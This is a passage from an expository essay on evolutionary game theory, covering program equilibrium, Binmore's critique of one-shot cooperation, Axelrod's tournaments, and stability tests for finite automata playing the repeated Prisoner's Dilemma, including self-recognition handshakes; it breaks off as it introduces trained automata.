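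The evolutionary half of this argument has two gaps. Selection may never stop, as in the cycle of handshakes and mimics. It can also stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium if no better strategy is available. For example, a population of only CooperateBots stays unchanged until a defector appears.

Binmore also follows biologists in calling Nash equilibria evolutionarily stable. In a footnote he gives the exact definition, which includes an extra condition about other strategies that do equally well against the residents, and says that biologists seldom worry about this condition. It matters in the program game because DefectBot fails it, so exact-copy programs can invade.

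### Can a machine be perfectly rational?

In the second part of the article, Binmore (1988) explored what it would mean to model rational players as computing machines. Suppose each machine receives a complete description of its opponent. The obvious way to build a machine that always chooses the best action against any opponent is to have it run the opponent's program and then pick the best reply. But when two such machines meet, each runs the other, which runs the first, and neither finishes.

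Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, develops Binmore's idea and shows that the answer depends on the game and on the default action a player takes if the machine never finishes.

A perfectly rational machine in this sense is easy to build for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is the best reply to either action, so DefectBot always makes the best reply without reading its opponent's program.

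In a game where both players want to choose the same action, a suitable machine exists if the players' default actions match. The machine reconstructs its own description, much as Howard's self-quoting program does, then runs the opponent on that description and copies the result. If the run never ends, both players take their default actions and so still choose the same action.

In other games no such machine exists for one of the players. Rubinstein proves this with a game in which one player has three actions, but a simpler game also works. Anne and Bob each show heads or tails, and a player whose machine never finishes shows heads. Anne wins if they match, and Bob wins if they differ. Whatever machine Bob chooses, Anne could have one that runs Bob's machine on the description of her own and copies the result. If Bob's machine doesn't finish, neither does Anne's, and both players show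 heads. They therefore match whether or not Bob's machine finishes, so it always makes the wrong choice against this opponent.

This result doesn't rule out program equilibria. In a program equilibrium, each program only has to be a best reply to the particular program it meets. The exact-copy program makes no predictions and calculates no best replies, so it can't get caught in a loop of mutual simulation.

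The Prisoner's Dilemma also shows that choosing the best action is different from being the best program. DefectBot always plays the best reply to its opponent's action, but it isn't the best program to send against an exact-copy program. No program is the best one to send against every opponent, and proving this requires no theory of computation. The best reply to an exact-copy program is a copy of its text, so two exact-copy programs with different wordings have different best replies.

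Two players who reason separately therefore can't work out from the rules which wording to submit. They need an agreement, a shared convention, or a selection process that has already made one wording common.

Rubinstein also asks what reason a player could give for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does" gives no definite answer when both players adopt it. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires players to know intentions that depend on their own choices. Rubinstein finds nothing illogical in "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me", because a machine can check whether it is true.

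Rubinstein doubts, however, that the lack of a perfectly rational machine is the best reason to study limited rationality. He thinks ordinary limits on time, memory and machine size create more interesting difficulties.

### Binmore's case against one-shot cooperation

Binmore rejects arguments that rational players should cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He attacked them at length in his book *Playing Fair* (1994), and in *Why all the fuss?* (2015) he calls the analysis of the game trivial and unworthy of its enormous literature.

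Binmore's central argument is that payoffs describe what a player would choose. Assigning 3 to exploiting a cooperator and 2 to cooperating with one means that the player would defect if they knew the opponent was going to cooperate. Assigning 0 to defecting against a defector and −1 to cooperating with one means that the player would also defect if they knew the opponent was going to defect. The player therefore doesn't need to know what the opponent will do. Critics object that this reduces the analysis to a tautology, and Binmore replies that nobody complains about 2 + 2 = 4 on those grounds. Players who care enough about each other to prefer cooperating have different payoffs, so they are playing a different game.

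Binmore calls Rapoport's argument from identical players the Symmetry Fallacy. Two identical players may well make the same choice, but neither's decision to cooperate would cause the other to cooperate. This resembles the reply he used to rehearse silently as a child when his mother asked what would happen if everybody behaved like that. It would be bad if everybody did, but one person's behaviour doesn't determine everybody else's.

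The philosopher David Gauthier offered another argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). People disposed to cooperate with others like themselves could do better than people who always pursue their own advantage, provided that others can see which disposition they have. The economist Robert Frank similarly suggested that people reveal their dispositions through involuntary facial expressions. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore calls this reasoning the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He notes that Charles Darwin had considered and rejected the idea, and that newspapers are full of reports of successful deceit.

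A player may abandon an intention even if others can see it. In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) argues against Gauthier that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one. Once Anne is convinced that Bob will cooperate, she does better by defecting, whatever she has announced. Only enforcement could change this, and Binmore thinks a theorist who assumes a means of enforcement has to explain where it comes from.

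Binmore acknowledges that slightly more than half of players cooperate the first time they play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But two independent surveys of related experiments, where people choose how much to contribute to a shared fund, found that about 90% of players end up contributing nothing after playing repeatedly against new partners.

Binmore's explanation is evolutionary. Newcomers bring habits from everyday life, where they will meet the same people again, and then adapt to the game they are playing. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a contribution game among the Orma people of East Africa, her assistants immediately recognised it as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. Villagers can punish people who don't pay into a real *harambee*, but they couldn't do so in the experiment.

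### Why program equilibrium survives these objections

Binmore's argument from the meaning of payoffs is about choosing actions, but players in a program game choose programs. Two exact-copy programs form a Nash equilibrium under the definition Binmore uses, so someone who agrees with him can accept program equilibrium without accepting that cooperation is rational in the original game.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction in discussing players who can see each other's strategies. If a conditional strategy is an intention, the other player has to wonder why anyone would carry it out when ignoring it gives a higher payoff. This problem disappears if the strategy is instead an algorithm that defines a kind of player. The philosopher Peter Danielson took the second approach and built a program that approximates Gauthier's cooperative disposition. It cooperates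 with itself and with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, but it gets stuck when paired with some other programs.

The rules of a program game guarantee two conditions that Gauthier's argument depends on. Each program reads the code its opponent will run, and no player can overrule their program after the opponent has read it. Binmore's demand for an explanation of enforcement therefore becomes a demand to explain how these rules come to hold.

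For software, an organiser may solve this problem by collecting the programs, showing each one the other's text and then running them, as lsusr did in the Darwin Game. The players then have to trust the organiser. Without an organiser, programs that display their real code would have to survive selection against impostors like those that end cooperation in Levine and Pesendorfer's model. Binmore's doubts about reading people's faces therefore apply equally to programs whose displayed code nobody can verify.

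### Many equilibria in the repeated game

Two players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation without readable code or an outside enforcer. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and both players use Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. With the payoffs used here, a player who always cooperates earns an average total of 2/(1 − *p*), while a player who defects gets 3 in that round and at most 0 in each later round. Neither player gains by defecting if *p* is at least 1/3.

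The folk theorem for repeated games generalises this example. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can support any outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. Binmore stresses that several game theorists had proved versions of the theorem by the early 1950s. Like Tennenholtz's theorem about programs, the folk theorem leaves players with far too many equilibria to choose from, including permanent defection.

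The political scientist Robert Axelrod nevertheless became famous for explaining cooperation in the repeated game. Binmore's 1998 review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod's second book on the subject, is scathing about much of this work but credits Axelrod with one important contribution. By letting strategies compete and multiply, Axelrod drew game theorists' attention to evolution as a way of selecting among the equilibria the folk theorem allows.

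### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. These programs could remember earlier moves but couldn't read each other's code. Rapoport submitted Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won the first tournament. It also won the second, which had 63 entries, all submitted by people who knew the results of the first.

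Axelrod next simulated a population that began with the 63 entries and in which more successful strategies became more common. Hoffmann (2000) reports in *Twenty Years on* that after 1,000 generations, strategies that reciprocate cooperation made up about 75% of the population, and that Tit-for-Tat was the most common of them. Axelrod attributed its success to four qualities. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first; it retaliates; it forgives; and its behaviour is clear enough for others to understand.

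Binmore uses later studies to question nearly all of this. John Nachbar noticed that Axelrod's simulation mistakenly used a game with a fixed number of rounds, in which players in a Nash equilibrium always defect. Cooperation survived in the simulation only because none of the 63 programs took advantage of the final rounds. When Nachbar simulated games of two and six rounds, with strategies that could remember the whole game, the populations converged on mutual defection.

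Bruce Linster repeated Axelrod's simulation with an infinitely repeated game and got similar results, so the mistake did not cause Axelrod's results. But Tit-for-Tat ended with only slightly more than 1/6 of the population. This is compatible with Hoffmann's figure of 75%, which is for all the reciprocating strategies together.

Linster also varied the starting shares of the 63 strategies. Axelrod had tried six starting points, and Tit-for-Tat had come out ahead from five of them. In Linster's systematic search, Tit-for-Tat was the most common survivor from only about a quarter of starting points.

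Linster then replaced the entries with all 26 finite automata that have at most two internal states. From a wide range of starting points, Grim ended up with more than half the population. Since Grim never forgives, forgiveness can't be essential to success. But Grim is nice and retaliates, and a population that uses it cooperates fully as long as nobody makes a mistake. The result counts against Axelrod's explanation of Tit-for-Tat's success, but not against the evolution of cooperation.

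Grim's success is not general either. Hoffmann describes a study by John Miller in which mutation and recombination produced new strategies. Only 3% of the behavioural traits that evolved would lock a strategy into the same action for the rest of a game, as Grim's response to a defection does.

### Do nice strategies last?

Niceness is harder to assess, because a population of existing strategies can't show what new ones would do. In a 1987 study, Axelrod ran 40 simulations of 50 generations each, using a genetic algorithm, which creates new strategies by mutation and by combining parts of old ones. At the end of 11 simulations, the strategies that Binmore calls mean machines, because they defect first, were thriving. Axelrod expected them to die out once they had eliminated the unconditional cooperators they exploited.

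Daniel Probst later ran far more simulations for far longer and found the opposite. Tit-for-Tat and similar strategies did well early on, but strategies that first test whether an opponent is exploitable won in the long run. The simplest example is Tat-for-Tit, which starts by defecting but soon cooperates with its own kind. The name "mean" is slightly misleading for these strategies, because they end up cooperating with one another in almost every round.

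Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu responded to similar claims for Tat-for-Tit by adding it and three other strategies to the original 63. Tat-for-Tit didn't take over. Binmore replies that this shows only that the population started with the wrong mix of strategies. With the payoffs used here, in a very long game, Tit-for-Tat and Tat-for-Tit each average about 2 per round against their own kind and 2/3 against each other. If they are the only strategies, whichever starts with more than half the population takes over, so a run that ends in Tit-for-Tat doesn't rule out the other equilibrium.

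Binmore gives no figures for Probst's long runs, and other simulations had different long-run results. Hoffmann ran a genetic algorithm for thousands of generations and found that cooperation and defection alternated. Unconditional cooperators spread by drift among reciprocators because nobody could tell the two apart. Defectors then exploited the unconditional cooperators. These cycles stopped when players sometimes made mistakes, which exposed the difference between reciprocators and unconditional cooperators.

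The victory of mean machines may also depend on pairs playing in isolation. Binmore describes a society of three people in which two play at a time while the third watches, and a newcomer replaces anyone who dies. If Olive joins Adam and Eve, and everyone punishes anyone they have seen defecting, Adam treats Olive well from the start because Eve is watching and will soon be his partner. Her punishment would outweigh what he could gain by testing whether Olive is exploitable.

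### What simulations can establish

More broadly, Binmore complains that Axelrod drew large conclusions from a few simulations without using theory to check them. Binmore, John Gale and Larry Samuelson examined a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide $4 and the other may reject it, leaving both with nothing. In a simple version, the proposer chooses between an equal split and a 3–1 split. Whether the replicator dynamics led to the outcome in which the proposer takes $3 depended on the starting share of each strategy in the population, and small changes to the process could disrupt the result or delay it enormously. For the full game, they ran half a million simulations and found that calculating to ten decimal places was not accurate enough.

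Hoffmann is kinder to Axelrod in his review. He notes that Axelrod knew cooperation was only one of many possible outcomes and was mainly interested in the conditions that favour it. Axelrod's 1984 book had already discussed most of the factors that later researchers varied, including the starting population, who meets whom, and errors. Across two decades of such studies, cooperation evolved under many different conditions, though defection sometimes evolved too. When cooperation did evolve, other reciprocating strategies usually accompanied or replaced Tit-for-Tat.

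In their studies, Bjørn Lomborg and Hoffmann both started with populations that always defected, allowed new strategies to arise, and saw cooperation evolve. Axelrod's simulation of the 63 entries couldn't have shown that selection can produce cooperation from such a start, because many cooperative strategies were present from the beginning.

### Is recognising a copy enough?

Axelrod thought that Tit-for-Tat's clarity helped because opponents could understand it and respond with cooperation. Binmore disagrees. He holds that cooperation can evolve as long as a mutant recognises its own copies, even if nobody else understands it.

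Robson's secret handshake and the invasion of DefectBots by exact-copy programs both support this claim. In both cases, though, recognition costs the mutants nothing.

In a repeated game, players without a separate signal have to identify themselves through their moves, and those moves affect their payoffs. Suppose *p* is 0.9, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average, and a few Tit-for-Tat players appear among players who always defect. Their opening cooperation works as a signal. They lose 1 against each defector, but each earns 20 against another Tit-for-Tat player. If their share of the population is *x*, they earn 20*x* − (1 − *x*) on average and the defectors earn 3*x*, so they spread only if *x* is more than 1/18, or about 5.6%. An exact-copy program has no such threshold because it can identify its opponent before moving.

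Recognition may also fail to help against residents who punish unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose that, in the same repeated game, a mutant enters a population of Grim players and identifies itself by defecting in the first round. Each resident then defects against it in every later round, so the mutant earns at most 3 from each resident, while residents earn 20 from each other. Even two mutants earn only 18 from each other, because both defect in the first round. The ability to recognise copies therefore helps a population leave universal defection, but not necessarily move from one cooperative equilibrium to another.

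Binmore's claim is also about how cooperation begins rather than whether it lasts. In the one-shot game, a mimic that learns the signal can destroy cooperation. In the repeated game, players can stop cooperating with a mimic as soon as it defects, so the signal doesn't have to be impossible to imitate.

The claim also depends on a mutant with the right ability appearing. Howard's self-recognising program took 37 lines of BASIC, and most small changes to DefectBot would produce nothing like it. Recognition by opening moves would arise much more easily, because an automaton with only a few internal states can both play the identifying moves and check for them.

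## Finite automata in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Programs that play each other repeatedly can recognise each other by their opening moves, even if they can't read each other's code. Economists have worked this idea out most precisely for finite automata, which are simple enough that theorems can cover every possible mutant.

### Three automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the opponent's last action determines which state comes next. DefectBot and CooperateBot need only one state. Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Tat-for-Tit need two, and all three start in state 1:

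| Automaton | State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 1 | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| **Grim** | 1 | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |
| **Tat-for-Tit** | 1 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Cooperate | 2 | 1 |

Tat-for-Tit follows a simple rule. It repeats its last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. The next table traces its play, with C for cooperation, D for defection and Tat-for-Tit's move first:

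| Opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average payoff to Tat-for-Tit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tat-for-Tit** | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | D, D | C, D | D, D | C, D | −½ |
| **CooperateBot** | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C | 3 |

Two copies of Tat-for-Tit defect once and then cooperate forever. CooperateBot doesn't defect in the first round, so Tat-for-Tit keeps exploiting it. DefectBot does, but it never cooperates afterwards, so Tat-for-Tit alternates between cooperating and defecting. DefectBot averages 1.5, less than the 2 that a second Tat-for-Tit would earn.

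The averages in the last column are for a game that never ends, so an opening of any fixed length does not affect them.

### The machine game

Ariel Rubinstein introduced the machine game in 1986. Each player chooses an automaton, and the two automata then play the infinitely repeated game. Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analysed its equilibria for players who also want to keep their automata simple. In the main version, players prefer the automaton with the higher average payoff and, if the averages are equal, the one with fewer states. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because the number of states matters only when payoffs tie, just as the second letter matters in alphabetical order only when the first letters are the same.

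This small preference for simplicity rules out Tit-for-Tat and Grim. Two Tit-for-Tat players never enter the defecting state, which is there only to deter defection, so either could switch to CooperateBot, use one fewer state and still average 2. Tat-for-Tit avoids this problem because two copies of it start in the defecting state before they cooperate. That state also punishes defection, so a player gains nothing by dropping it.

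Permanent defection remains an equilibrium. Nothing averages more than 0 against DefectBot, and no automaton has fewer states.

Many other outcomes are also possible in equilibrium. Rubinstein and Abreu found that in two-action symmetric games like this one, every pair of equilibrium payoffs lies on one of two lines. One line joins mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the other joins the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other. Automata in equilibrium can therefore cooperate in almost any fraction of rounds, from none to all. Simplicity narrows the range of equilibria considerably, but it doesn't determine how much the players cooperate.

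### Why the usual stability test fails

Evolutionary stability doesn't settle the matter either. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy without random choices is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game, which cast doubt on some of Axelrod's conclusions about reciprocity. Every strategy has look-alikes that make the same moves against it and differ only in situations that never arise between them. A look-alike earns the same as the original in every meeting, so selection can't remove it without a preference for simplicity.

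Rare mutants of a third kind can even give a look-alike the advantage. Suppose a population of Tit-for-Tat contains a few players who cooperate unless their opponent has defected twice in a row. Everyone cooperates. Then a few mutants appear that defect in the first round and copy their opponents from then on. Tit-for-Tat and these mutants retaliate against each other forever, so Tit-for-Tat averages 1 against them, while the more tolerant players overlook the first defection and average 2. If mutation keeps supplying such opponents, the tolerant players spread, and a strategy that defects every other round can then earn 2.5 from them.

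Neutral stability, which allows mutants that behave like the incumbents, is too weak a test. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, gives the example of ALT, which alternates between cooperation and defection but defects forever once either player breaks the pattern. Two ALT players earn an average payoff of 1. A mutant that breaks the pattern averages at most 0 against them, and one that follows it does no better than they do. Patterns with more defections resist mutants in the same way, so a stable population's average payoff can be arbitrarily close to 0.

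### Binmore and Samuelson's theorem

Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in repeated games played by finite automata*, brought the preference for simplicity into the stability test. Let *u*(*s*, *m*) now be the average payoff per round of automaton *s* against automaton *m*, and let |*s*| be the number of states in *s*. An automaton *s* passes their test if, for every other automaton *m*, one of these conditions holds:

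- *u*(*s*, *s*) > *u*(*m*, *s*)
- *u*(*s*, *s*) = *u*(*m*, *s*) and *u*(*s*, *m*) > *u*(*m*, *m*)
- *u*(*s*, *s*) = *u*(*m*, *s*), *u*(*s*, *m*) = *u*(*m*, *m*) and |*s*| ≤ |*m*|

The first two conditions are the standard test for evolutionary stability. If two automata tie on both, the third condition favours the smaller one, or allows them to coexist if they are the same size.

DefectBot fails because of Tit-for-Tat, which also averages 0 against DefectBot but averages 2 against itself. Tit-for-Tat fails because CooperateBot does equally well with one fewer state. ALT fails for the same reason. Two ALT players never use the state in which they defect forever, so an automaton that alternates whatever its opponent does can do equally well with two states instead of three. Tat-for-Tit passes because only automata that end up cooperating with it can average 2 against it, and neither one-state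 automaton does.

The test rejects every automaton that cooperates too little with copies of itself. For example, it rejects a four-state automaton that defects for three rounds and then alternates between cooperation and defection. If the opponent departs from this pattern, the automaton goes back to the start.

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
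|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Cooperate | 3 | 1 |

Two copies of the automaton earn an average payoff of 1 against each other and use all four states, and the pair is an equilibrium of the machine game. DefectBot averages only 0.75 against the automaton.

Now suppose a mutant appears that cooperates in the first round. If its opponent also cooperates, the opponent is another mutant, and the mutant keeps cooperating for as long as the opponent does. If its opponent defects, the mutant starts behaving exactly like a resident, beginning in state 1. A resident opponent is still in state 1 too, so from the second round on they play as two residents would.

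The mutant loses 1 in the first round and falls a round behind, but neither affects its long-run average payoff. It averages 1 against residents, the same as residents average against each other, and 2 against other mutants. None of the conditions that would keep it out is met, so the residents can't resist it. This is Robson's secret handshake, except that a move replaces the separate signal.

The handshake works because the residents can't respond to an unfamiliar move by defecting forever. Grim can, but it needs a state that it never uses against copies of itself. An automaton that passes through all its states in ordinary play can always return to ordinary play after a deviation. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) explains that when an automaton has no unused states, a mutant can identify how it behaves and respond as well as possible, while still cooperating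 fully with copies of itself.

Binmore and Samuelson proved that an automaton that passes their test must maximise the players' total payoff when it plays a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies must therefore cooperate in every round after some opening phase. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the first successful mutant will last. The five-state mutant in the example uses only its first state against a copy of itself, so CooperateBot can replace it.

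Binmore and Samuelson also extend the test to mixed populations, in which different automata may depend on one another, because a test that allows look-alikes has to cover such populations. They again conclude that only outcomes with the highest total payoff survive.

Mixed populations can still be vulnerable. A "toothless" version of Tat-for-Tit starts the same way but, once it cooperates, keeps cooperating whatever its opponent does. It has two states and earns the same as Tat-for-Tit when no other programs are present. DefectBot averages 1.5 against Tat-for-Tit and 3 against the toothless version, so it does better than both once more than a third of the population is toothless. Tat-for-Tit protects the toothless version up to that point but gains nothing by doing so.

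### Volij's defence of always defecting

Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, accepts the machine game's preferences but puts the comparison of states earlier in the test. An automaton *s* is evolutionarily stable in this version if, for every other automaton *m*, one of these holds:

- *u*(*s*, *s*) > *u*(*m*, *s*)
- *u*(*s*, *s*) = *u*(*m*, *s*) and |*s*| < |*m*|
- *u*(*s*, *s*) = *u*(*m*, *s*), |*s*| = |*m*| and *u*(*s*, *m*) > *u*(*m*, *m*)

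DefectBot now passes. Tit-for-Tat earns the same average against DefectBot but has one more state, so it loses the comparison before its payoff against itself is considered. The only other one-state automaton, CooperateBot, averages −1 against DefectBot. The four-state automaton can also resist invasion by the handshake mutant, which has five states.

No other automaton passes. If an automaton with several states is in equilibrium with itself, it has a look-alike of the same size that makes the same moves against it but ignores what the opponent does. The look-alike can't punish anyone, so the best reply to it is DefectBot. Volij shows that even a group of look-alikes can't be stable, because it would have to include those that ignore their opponents.

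The two tests differ in which they treat as smaller, the penalty for an additional state or the share of mutants in the population. Suppose each additional state lowers a player's payoff by a small amount *k* per round, and Tit-for-Tat players make up a share *x* of a population of DefectBots. They gain 2*x* on average from meeting each other, so they spread if *x* is more than *k*/2. Binmore and Samuelson in effect assume that *k* is smaller than any share of mutants, while Volij assumes that a new mutant's share is smaller than any *k*.

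In a finite population, either assumption can be the better approximation. If *k* is 0.01, two Tit-for-Tat players are enough to earn more than the DefectBots in a population of 100, but 51 are needed in a population of 10,000. Van Veelen and Garcia therefore associate Binmore and Samuelson's test with small populations and low costs, and Volij's with large populations and high costs.

Volij objects that the preferences in Binmore and Samuelson's model are discontinuous. A player facing only DefectBots prefers DefectBot to Tit-for-Tat because DefectBot is smaller, but prefers Tit-for-Tat if even a tiny share of the population plays it. An automaton can therefore pass Binmore and Samuelson's test without being an equilibrium of the machine game, if the set of available automata is suitably restricted.

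The choice of test matters more here than the size of the cost. In 1996 the economist David Cooper gave each state a small positive cost, required only neutral stability, and found that almost any average payoff from 0 to 2 was possible. Volij shows that neutral stability gives the same wide range with lexicographic preferences, and that the strict test selects DefectBot with either kind of cost.

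Volij supports the result with a model of how the population changes. Automata may have no more than a fixed number of states, and in each period every player observes the automata of fewer than half the others and switches to a best reply. With probability one, the population ends up with only DefectBots. At some point, everyone may by chance choose the same automaton. A best reply to a single automaton never has more states than that automaton, so from then on the number of states cannot rise. If the number stays above one, the players may eventually all choose a best reply that ignores its opponent, and after that they all choose DefectBot.

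Since this happens without mutations, the result doesn't depend on how often different mutations occur. But players have to calculate best replies from the complete list of automata, including ones nobody uses. Players who imitate others, as in Levine and Pesendorfer's model, could not bring back DefectBot once it had disappeared.

### Fudenberg and Maskin's rare mistakes

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, derived efficiency from different assumptions. Their players don't care about the number of states, but they occasionally take an action they didn't intend. Bernergård (2010), in a summary with the same title, explains that mistakes are infinitely rare in this model. Players first compare average payoffs without mistakes. If these are equal, they compare payoffs after one mistake, then after two, and so on. Strategies must be finitely complex,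 and the stability test is a version of neutral stability.

When two ALT players meet, one of them eventually breaks the pattern by accident, and both then defect forever. Maskin describes a mutant that behaves like ALT until this happens, but cooperates in the following round. It then cooperates forever if the other player also cooperated in that round, and defects forever if not. Against ALT, the mutant loses payoff in only one round, so it still averages 0 after the break. Against another mutant it averages nearly 2, whereas ALT would average 0.

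Norman (2006) summarises the general argument in *Learning to Forgive*. If a strategy is inefficient, mistakes will eventually lead to the situation where it does worst. A mutant can copy the strategy in every other situation and send its signal in this one, where it has nothing to lose from punishment. A stable strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma must therefore cooperate in the long run, even after mistakes.

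Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that such strategies exist. One of them, which Norman calls perfect Tit-for-Tat, cooperates in the first round and later cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. It has the same state table as Tat-for-Tit but starts in the cooperating state. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating. Two ordinary Tit-for-Tat players would keep retaliating until another mistake happened to stop them.

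Mistakes also change Boyd and Lorberbaum's conclusion, because they create situations that would not otherwise arise, so strategies that otherwise behave identically can earn different payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

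Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, mistakes don't guarantee efficiency. Maskin gives a game in which a stable pair of players earns 2 each, although they could share a total of 5. A player who deviates is punished by receiving 1 while the other receives 4. Since the punishment already produces the highest possible total, there is never a point at which both players could gain from a mutant's signal.

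The three tests give different verdicts on the same automata in the Prisoner's Dilemma with long-run average payoffs:

| Automaton | Binmore and Samuelson | Volij | Fudenberg and Maskin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | fails | passes | fails |
| **Tit-for-Tat** | fails | fails | fails |
| **ALT** | fails | fails | fails |
| **Tat-for-Tit** | passes | fails | passes |
| **Perfect Tit-for-Tat** | fails | fails | passes |

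Both routes to efficiency depend on a signal that doesn't lower a player's payoff, but they deal with permanent punishment differently. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, a preference for simplicity removes punishments that players never use. In Fudenberg and Maskin's, mistakes trigger the punishments, after which a signal can't make matters worse. Volij's result comes from considering the number of states before how well mutants do against one another.

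### When the opening has a cost

Schlag (1993) objects in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* that long-run average payoffs make little sense in an evolving population. Each generation has to finish its games before it can reproduce, so the games can't go on forever. If another round follows with a probability *p* below 1, early rounds count towards the payoff and a handshake lowers it.

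The mutant that cooperates in the first round then does slightly worse than the four-state residents when it meets one of them. It can still spread, but only after its share of the population passes a threshold. The next table compares this threshold with the one for Tit-for-Tat among DefectBots, leaving aside the cost of states:

| Probability of another round | Average number of rounds | Tit-for-Tat among DefectBots | Handshake mutant among four-state residents |
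|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The thresholds approach zero as games get longer but never reach it. Binmore and Samuelson's test applies only to mutants that are arbitrarily rare, so even a tiny payoff disadvantage is enough to keep them out. According to Schlag, the test then accepts any automaton that is in equilibrium with itself and returns to its first state after a deviation. With discounting, the theorem therefore no longer singles out efficient outcomes.

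Fudenberg and Maskin's result is less sensitive. Maskin reports a later version in which players discount future payoffs and sometimes make mistakes. If the discount rate and the probability of a mistake are both low enough, the payoff of a stable strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma must still be close to 2.

Discounting also means that Tat-for-Tit loses payoff by defecting in the first round. If *p* is 0.9, two copies earn 18 on average over a whole game instead of 20. But when each state lowers an automaton's payoff, cooperation is impossible without such a loss. Schlag proves that any automaton in equilibrium with itself must defect in the first round. It can keep a state for punishment only if it also uses that state in ordinary play, which it does in the first round. With the payoffs used here, Tat-for-Tit is in equilibrium with itself only if *p* is above ½ and each state lowers its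 payoff by a small enough amount.

Schlag then studied these automata with the replicator dynamics. DefectBot is the only single automaton that can recover from every sufficiently small invasion, but the invasions it can survive shrink as games get longer and the penalty per state gets smaller. Tat-for-Tit keeps a much larger margin. For the payoffs used here, Schlag's formula gives a margin of one sixth of the population in the limit of very long games and very small penalties.

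Tat-for-Tit's recovery depends on a three-state automaton that defects until its opponent retaliates. This automaton forever exploits look-alikes of Tat-for-Tit that never retaliate, but it ends up cooperating with Tat-for-Tit itself. If *p* is 0.9 and the penalty per state is almost zero, it earns more than Tat-for-Tit once the look-alikes exceed 7% of the population. A few of these exploiters therefore stop the look-alikes from becoming common enough to endanger cooperation. Without the exploiters, the look-alikes could spread by drift until a new mutant could take over.

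Drift can also lead a population out of defection. Van Veelen and Garcia point out that if each additional state lowers an automaton's payoff only very slightly, larger automata that always defect against each other are almost as successful as DefectBot. Some of them respond to cooperation in ways that can let cooperative mutants invade. In their simulations, average cooperation rose as the penalty per state fell.

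### Opening moves compared with exact text

Unlike an exact-copy program, an automaton needs at least one opening round to learn about its opponent, and later rounds to use what it has learned.

The opening also reveals much less than a complete text, because it shows the opponent's past moves but not what the opponent will do next. In the example with four-state residents, a mimic that plays the opening and then defects earns 3 from a handshake mutant in the second round, but the mutant then goes back to behaving like a resident.

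Look-alikes that don't punish defection are harder to deal with, because they behave like the original until someone exploits them. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would reject them, along with every harmless variant, whereas automata accept any variant that plays the same way. A copying error in a rarely used state does no immediate damage to cooperation, but it may leave the population less able to defend it.

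Recognizing partners by their opening moves has another advantage when a population has settled on too little cooperation. Exact-copy programs lock the population into that outcome. But residents that judge only by moves can return to their usual pattern after an unfamiliar opening, so in a long enough game a mutant can earn almost as much from them as they earn from each other, while cooperating fully with its own kind.

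## Self-recognition and turnover in simulated evolution

Theorems about finite automata show which mutants could spread, but not whether random changes would ever produce them. In the Darwin Game and in Wiseman and Yilankaya's model, people wrote the recognition rules in advance. Computer simulations can instead start from arbitrary strategies and let mutation and selection change them. In some simulations, handshakes evolved that nobody had designed. Others ran long enough to show how cooperation collapses and returns.

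### A contest between 164 strategies

*Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) compared 164 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies came from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection with more than 50 contributors, and ranged from Tit-for-Tat to neural networks. More than half used the whole history of a match, and none used knowledge of how many rounds a match would last.

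For every pair of strategies, Knight and colleagues ran Moran processes without mutation in populations of 2 to 14 members until one strategy had taken over. They measured a strategy's strength as an invader by its average chance of taking over when it started with one member, and its strength as a resister by its average chance of doing so when it started with all members but one.

They also trained three automata, called TF1, TF2 and TF3, specifically for the Moran process. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered candidate automata and kept the most successful. Each candidate started with half of a small population while one of 150 library strategies had the other half, and its score was its average chance of taking over. Nothing in the score rewarded recognition as such. After fewer than 50 generations of training, two of the three automata used a handshake:

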